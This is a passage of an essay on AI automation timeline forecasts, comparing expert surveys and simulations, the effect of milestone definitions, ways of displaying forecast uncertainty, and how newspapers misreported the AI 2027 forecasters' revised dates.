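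For a forecast of *full* automation, the occupation date of 2116 deserves more weight than it usually gets, because full automation depends on when the hardest jobs can be automated. But 2116 is difficult to defend alongside the task date of 2047, and a reader who has seen only one of these dates doesn't know how much it depends on the wording of the question.

### Lower bars and other definitions

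Other surveys have changed the milestone itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey in which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from O\*NET, so new kinds of work didn't count. Gruetzemacher's respondents put 25 years between 90% and 99% of tasks, which suggests that this standard is much easier to meet than one requiring every task.

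Even specialists mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, discusses the gap of nearly seventy years but describes the task milestone in the words of an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Matching a typical human in most professions is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.

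Some researchers think AI has already reached the milestone under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five, which puts the median answer around the end of the decade. The poll is small, but its definition alone would produce a much earlier date than a question about every occupation.

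### The fourth AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest survey answers, collected in December 2024. The task date moved from 2047 to 2042 and the occupation date from 2116 to 2098. The new task date is close to the 2043 median from Davidson's simulation, but this is weak confirmation because the survey answers and the simulation both predate most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

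The delay matters more than it would in a slower field. By Kwa's guesses, the share of AI research tasks that AI could do roughly doubled during 2025. The respondents hadn't seen that change, so their answers are best read as opinions from the end of 2024.

The response rate has fallen with every round, from 21% in 2016 to about 17%, then 15%, and now 10%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. If the respondents gave an average chance of 50% by 2042 and those who didn't reply would have said 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41%.

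One forum commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected to the previous round's 15% response rate, suggesting that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts has replied that it paid respondents $50, that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys, in which those with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a response rate of around 10%. Finally, it points out that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else.

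These are good answers to the claim that worried people inflated the risk figures. They are less informative about dates, because a researcher can expect early automation without worrying about it. The most relevant evidence about dates is that people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected machines to surpass people sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the date earlier.

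Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because AI Impacts finds participants through conferences where those companies now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. A sample with more company staff might therefore give an earlier date, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because it might overrepresent people with a financial interest in rapid progress.

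AI Impacts itself calls individual experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". The predictions differ so much that most must be far off, although their average could still be accurate.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

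Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

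2050 is a conditional median, so at face value the overall chance by then is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058.

That calculation is only approximate, because the median expert on one question needn't be the median expert on the other. Three invented experts show how far off it can be:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
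|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 2070 | 25% | 24% |
| Second expert | 80% | 2040 | 70% | 56% |
| Third expert | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 25%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

The question also asks experts to predict what the panel will agree on, so an expert who is sure that AGI will exist, but expects colleagues to argue about it for years, should give a later date. In 2025, the institute misdescribed the answers to a related question. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of 2030, and the institute first presented the average prediction, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. If every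 expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average would still be 23%, but none of them would expect the scenario to win a majority. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though its milestone excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, both of which should make it easier to reach. The 90th-percentile standard and the need for agreement make it harder, and the panel isn't a sample of conference authors. The two medians don't show how much each difference contributes. But if the panel is right about office work, the automation of all work should come later still.

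### Whether the experts are too slow

Experts in the same round also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which allows a check on the panel. The best published result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an AI model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster put that date at 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours in mid-2030 means one doubling every 21 months, compared with every seven months in the long-run trend. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 roughly follows that trend, so they seem to have expected a sharp slowdown soon afterwards.

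AI Impacts' respondents may also have expected progress to be too slow, since their task date has moved earlier in all three repeat surveys. If forecasters use the available evidence well, their revisions should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year has reason to choose it now. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, and the first moved the date by only a year, but they suggest the same kind of error as the panel's forecasts of time horizons.

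Still, experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks haven't necessarily put the automation date too late. They might predict too little progress on software tests and be right that messy work will take decades to automate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a good record over one year doesn't yet show whose long-range date to trust.

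### What a survey can add to a simulation

Survey respondents can consider possibilities that a model's equations exclude. For example, Davidson's simulation rules out the possibility that full automation depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, and 19% thought current methods are sufficient.

A pooled survey curve also includes disagreement between people, while a Monte Carlo simulation usually includes only the uncertainty of one person or team. That disagreement can be very large. In 2025, the top quarter of experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and the bottom quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

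If a survey's median date moves from 2047 to 2042, the answers don't show whether the researchers surveyed revised their view of chips, algorithms or the difficulty of the last tasks. With a simulation, an analyst can find out which input moved the date by sorting the runs. The analyst can also add a new measurement to a simulation within an afternoon, whereas the fourth AI Impacts survey took 21 months to appear. A simulation also has to apply one definition throughout, so it can't put the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task.

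Survey designers can recover some of this by asking conditional questions. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI's research ability. Comparing their answers across those results shows which measurements would change their forecasts. The pilot had only 18 participants, so it is more useful as a test of the method than as a source of dates.

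## How the uncertainty is displayed and reported

A simulation produces thousands of dates, but most readers see only a chart of them or a single year in a headline. Each format omits part of the distribution, and what it omits affects which mistakes readers make.

### Tables and probability curves

A percentile table is easy to quote, and an entry such as "2100 or later" shows that some runs ended without AI automating nearly all tasks. But it doesn't distinguish runs that would have reached that point in 2101 from runs that never would have.

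The program sorts each column of the table separately, so a row usually combines values from different runs. In Davidson's simulation, the median dates for 20% and 100% automation are 2038.3 and 2043.3, five years apart, but the median time between the two milestones is 2.9 years. The 2.9-year figure also excludes runs that don't reach both milestones.

A density curve shows how much probability each year gets. Its highest point is the mode, the most likely single year. The median is harder to see, because readers have to judge areas to find it. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can be:

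| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival that year | 10% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 24% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of it | 10% | 28% | 43% | 55% | 64% | 71% | 76% | |

Although 2027 is the most likely year (the mode), the milestone has only an 18% chance of arriving then. The median is around the end of July 2029.

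The area under a density curve should be less than 100% when some runs never reach automation of nearly all tasks. If the charting software rescales the area to 100%, the chart shows the distribution conditional on reaching it, even if the chart isn't labeled that way. With 11% of runs missing, rescaling raises every year's probability by about an eighth.

A cumulative curve avoids this problem. It shows the chance of arrival by each date, so readers can find the median where the curve crosses 50%, and its final height is the share of runs that reach full automation. But it can look much like a curve of the automation fraction, because both are S-shaped and have percentages on the vertical axis. A cumulative curve at 50% in 2043 means that AI can do all tasks by 2043 in half of the runs, not that AI does half of all tasks that year.

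### Sample runs, yearly medians and sliders

METR plots 40 sample runs of Kwa's model as separate lines, which show how each run reaches a milestone. Probability curves show only when runs reach it. The automation fraction is on a logit axis, so the step from 99% to 99.9% gets almost as much height as the step from 90% to 99%. On an ordinary axis, the lines would crowd together near the top, where readers most want to compare them. But the logit axis makes late progress look larger than it is, because going from 99% to 99.9% removes only a tenth as much human work as going from 90% to 99%.

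The same 40 runs appear in several panels, so readers can see which conditions occur together. Human and AI coders each have much less compute than today in runs that reach 99% around 2030, and about as much as today in runs that reach it around 2035.

Forty lines are too few to show rare outcomes reliably. An outcome with a 5% probability has a 13% chance of not appearing in any of the 40 lines, and one with a 1% probability has a 67% chance. METR also stops each line at 99.9999% automation to avoid numerical errors, so only the slower runs still have lines at later dates.

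A modeller may be tempted to replace the bundle with one clean curve through the median automation fraction in each year. That curve isn't one possible future, as three invented runs show:

| Automation fraction | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Early jump, then a plateau | 30% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Late jump | 20% | 25% | 30% | 99% |
| Yearly median | 30% | 50% | 60% | 84% |

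The median curve follows the early-jump run at first, the steady run in 2029 and 2031, and then the early-jump run again, a path that no single run takes. Two of the three runs rise by at least 50 percentage points within two years, but the largest rise in the median curve is 24 points, so someone planning from it would expect gradual change.

A median curve calculated year by year can mislead when the runs' curves cross, because a different run may be in the middle each year. If the same run were in the middle every year, the median curve would be that run. Yearly averages can mislead even when the curves don't cross. If every run jumps from 20% to 100% within a year, but the year of the jump varies from 2030 to 2045, the average rises gradually for 15 years.

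Each dot in Davidson's scatter plot is one simulation run, with the year of full automation on the horizontal axis and the number of years since 20% automation on the vertical axis. Runs that reach full automation early also tend to have fast transitions from 20%. One reason is that if full automation needs only slightly more effective compute than today's largest training run has, the effective compute gap must be small. Another is that at an early date the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips, so companies could expand it quickly.

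Runs in which near-full automation doesn't arrive can't be plotted on this chart. The pattern among the remaining runs comes from the model's assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence. The AI Futures Model contains a similar link, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project isn't sure that link is right. He thinks a late transition might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

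Interactive sliders let readers replace the modeller's inputs with their own and see whether a disagreement about an input changes the forecast much. But readers can choose an absurd value as easily as a sensible one, and moving one slider at a time has the same limitations as any other one-at-a-time analysis. The defaults matter too, because many visitors never change them. On the AI Futures Model's website, the default dates came from a single run with Lifland's median inputs, and several newspapers mistook them for Kokotajlo's forecast.

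### Experiments on reading uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reporting uncertainty makes people trust a figure and its source less. In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the true value might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This favours printing a forecast's range over calling the forecast "very uncertain".

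Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) proposed the quantile dot plot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* It shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. If there are 20, each stands for 5%, and readers can count dots instead of judging areas. In an experiment on predicted bus arrivals, people's probability estimates were modestly more consistent with dot plots than with density curves, which produced about 1.15 times the variance.

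*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) then tested how such displays affect decisions, paying people according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. People who saw a 50-dot quantile dotplot achieved 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw cumulative curves did nearly as well.

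A 20-dot plot of Davidson's dates for full automation would have two dots before 2030, ten before mid-2043, and two in a column marked "2100 or later". Most readers could probably remember this plot more easily than a density curve.

In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) animated uncertainty by showing people random draws from a distribution, one after another. Viewers of the animation were much more accurate than viewers of static charts when a question involved two or three quantities, such as how often one would exceed another. For most questions about one quantity, accuracy was about the same. Animation might therefore suit a forecast with several milestones. Each frame could show one run's dates for automated coding and automated research, so viewers would see how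 the gap between them varies.

These results apply only partly to full automation. It happens once, so readers can't learn from repeated experience what two dots in 20 mean, as someone who takes the same bus every day can. The bus experiments could also score answers against a known distribution. An automation forecast comes from equations that may be wrong, so a person can read the chart perfectly and still be badly misled. Dots may make this worse, because readers could mistake simulated runs for a record of past cases.

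The trust experiments were about facts that somebody had already estimated, such as how many people had migrated. They provide little evidence about how people react to a range that covers most of a lifetime, or to a forecaster who changes the range every few months.

### What forecasters add by hand

All-things-considered forecasts can differ a lot from the model output behind them:

| Forecast | Percentile | Model output | Forecaster's belief |
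|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland: date of the Automated Coder | 50th | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| | 90th | 2062 | 2085 |
| Davidson: years from 20% to 100% automation, whole economy | 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| | 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| | 90th | 12.5 | 20 |
| Davidson: the same, AI research only | 10th | 1.6 | 1 |
| | 50th | 4.3 | 5 |
| | 90th | 14.6 | 25 |

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations he doesn't know about. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the earlier model's date was December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought his own date looked better. He adjusts less this time because the new model has been tested more. He also expects shortages of training data to slow progress somewhat, whereas the model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

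His 10th percentile is 2027.5, five years before his median, and his 90th percentile is more than 52 years after it. Quoting only "2032" leaves out this long tail of later dates.

Lifland adjusts the same model's forecast in the opposite direction for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for this later milestone was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thinks progress after automated coding will be faster than the model predicts, because the model doesn't include the automation of hardware research or the wider economy.

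Davidson's own median transition length for the whole economy is close to his simulation's, but his range is wider in both directions. He considers very short transitions more likely than in the simulation because AI's abilities could jump suddenly near full automation, which a narrow effective compute gap can't represent. He also considers long transitions more likely because training and deploying AI could be delayed. The 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th in the simulation and about 67 times in his own beliefs. The simulated figures cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, and Davidson doesn't state that condition for his beliefs, so the upper ends may not be strictly comparable.

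In December 2025, Kokotajlo also kept his model's median but widened both ends of the distribution. He gave about a 9% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and about 6% that it still wouldn't exist in 2050. His intuition was that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

These adjustments are hard to check. Davidson made his by eye and described his probabilities as "massively in flux". An adjustment has no recorded inputs, so an analyst can't sort model runs to find out what drives it. Publishing both the model's numbers and the adjusted ones at least lets readers see how far the forecaster moved the model's results.

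### How a scenario became a prediction for 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story had to use specific dates, and many readers took them as the forecast.

The story's year, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when work on the draft began in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though 2027 was still the most likely single year. Kokotajlo considered moving the story back a year but decided that rewriting it would take a lot of time and hardly change its implications. The later median went into a footnote.

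In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't rule out AGI during that term, because a median around 2030 puts about half of the probability before 2030, some of it before 2029.

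More newspapers reported a delay after the AI Futures Model came out. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by saying that the expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised the Guardian's article on the subject in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. By that account, the Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that other team members expected later dates, but it still contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

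In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed three errors in such articles. Some implied that the scenario's authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the result of a single run using median inputs. Some attributed the website's default dates to Kokotajlo. The project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

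Comparing medians for the same person and milestone gives a much smaller delay:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario's year against the press's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The last two rows follow the project's convention of treating a year without a month as the middle of that year. Both men had moved to later dates, so the newspapers got the direction of the change right. The project wrote to each publication's contact address. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the authors reported that only one publication had replied, and that it denied its article contained any error.

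Whether a forecast appears to have moved earlier or later also depends on where the comparison starts. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. A chart that begins in April 2025 shows his median moving later, while one that begins in 2018 shows it moving about four decades earlier. The 2018 figure is reconstructed from a single probability he gave on a forecasting site.

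A median can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. In the invented forecast above, if 2026 passes without the milestone, dropping that year's 10% and rescaling the rest moves the median from the end of July 2029 to the end of December 2029. A newspaper could report this as a five-month delay, although the forecaster had learned only that the milestone didn't happen in 2026, which they already thought unlikely to be the year.

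One advantage of a specific scenario over a distribution is that people can check it step by step. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo put it closer to 75%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category had already given 75% in February, with a median of 84%.

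### The headlines turn round

By November 2026, headlines pointed to earlier dates instead, mainly because of METR's study of progress inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If Lifland's new view is right, his December 2025 decision to move the model's date for automated coding later was a mistake, but the outcome isn't known yet.

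According to the post's title, it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen" in 2027, but the forecast in the text assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives before 2028. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) says superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That date is the early end of a range, while January's headlines about a delay described the middle. A reader who compared the two would overestimate how far opinion had moved, although it had moved a lot.

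The new forecasts aren't a consensus. thezvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. It adds that Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from judging METR's data.

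Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts plot success on tidy benchmark tasks, which readers mistake for success at real work. He says that inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts imply. If he is right, redrawing the uncertainty band won't fix the charts, because the vertical axis measures the wrong thing.

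### What to look for beside a date

Headlines often give only a median, or a mode that looks like one. Two forecasts with the missing details filled in are much harder to misread:

| | Lifland, Automated Coder | Davidson, full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI could replace an AI company's coding staff | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks in the economy |
| Median | Mid-2032 | 2043 |
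| Arrival probability | 90% by 2085 | 89% before 2100 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | Mid-2027 to 2085 | 2029 to 2100 or later |
| Main assumptions | Time horizons on software tasks are a guide to automated coding | Enough compute would suffice with existing methods; no delay in deployment |
| Version | Own belief, December 2025 | Model output, 2023 |
| Inputs that move the date most | Current doubling time, whether doublings get easier, horizon required | Training requirement |

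The two medians are 11 years apart but are for different milestones, so they don't conflict. Someone could expect automated coding in 2032 and automation of the rest of cognitive work a decade later.

Forecasts also change between versions. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times between April and November 2026, so an undated quotation could be several years out. Figures for the same quantity can differ even within one document. Davidson's table puts the 90th percentile for the length of the transition from 20% to 100% automation at 12.5 years, while his longer summary gives 11.
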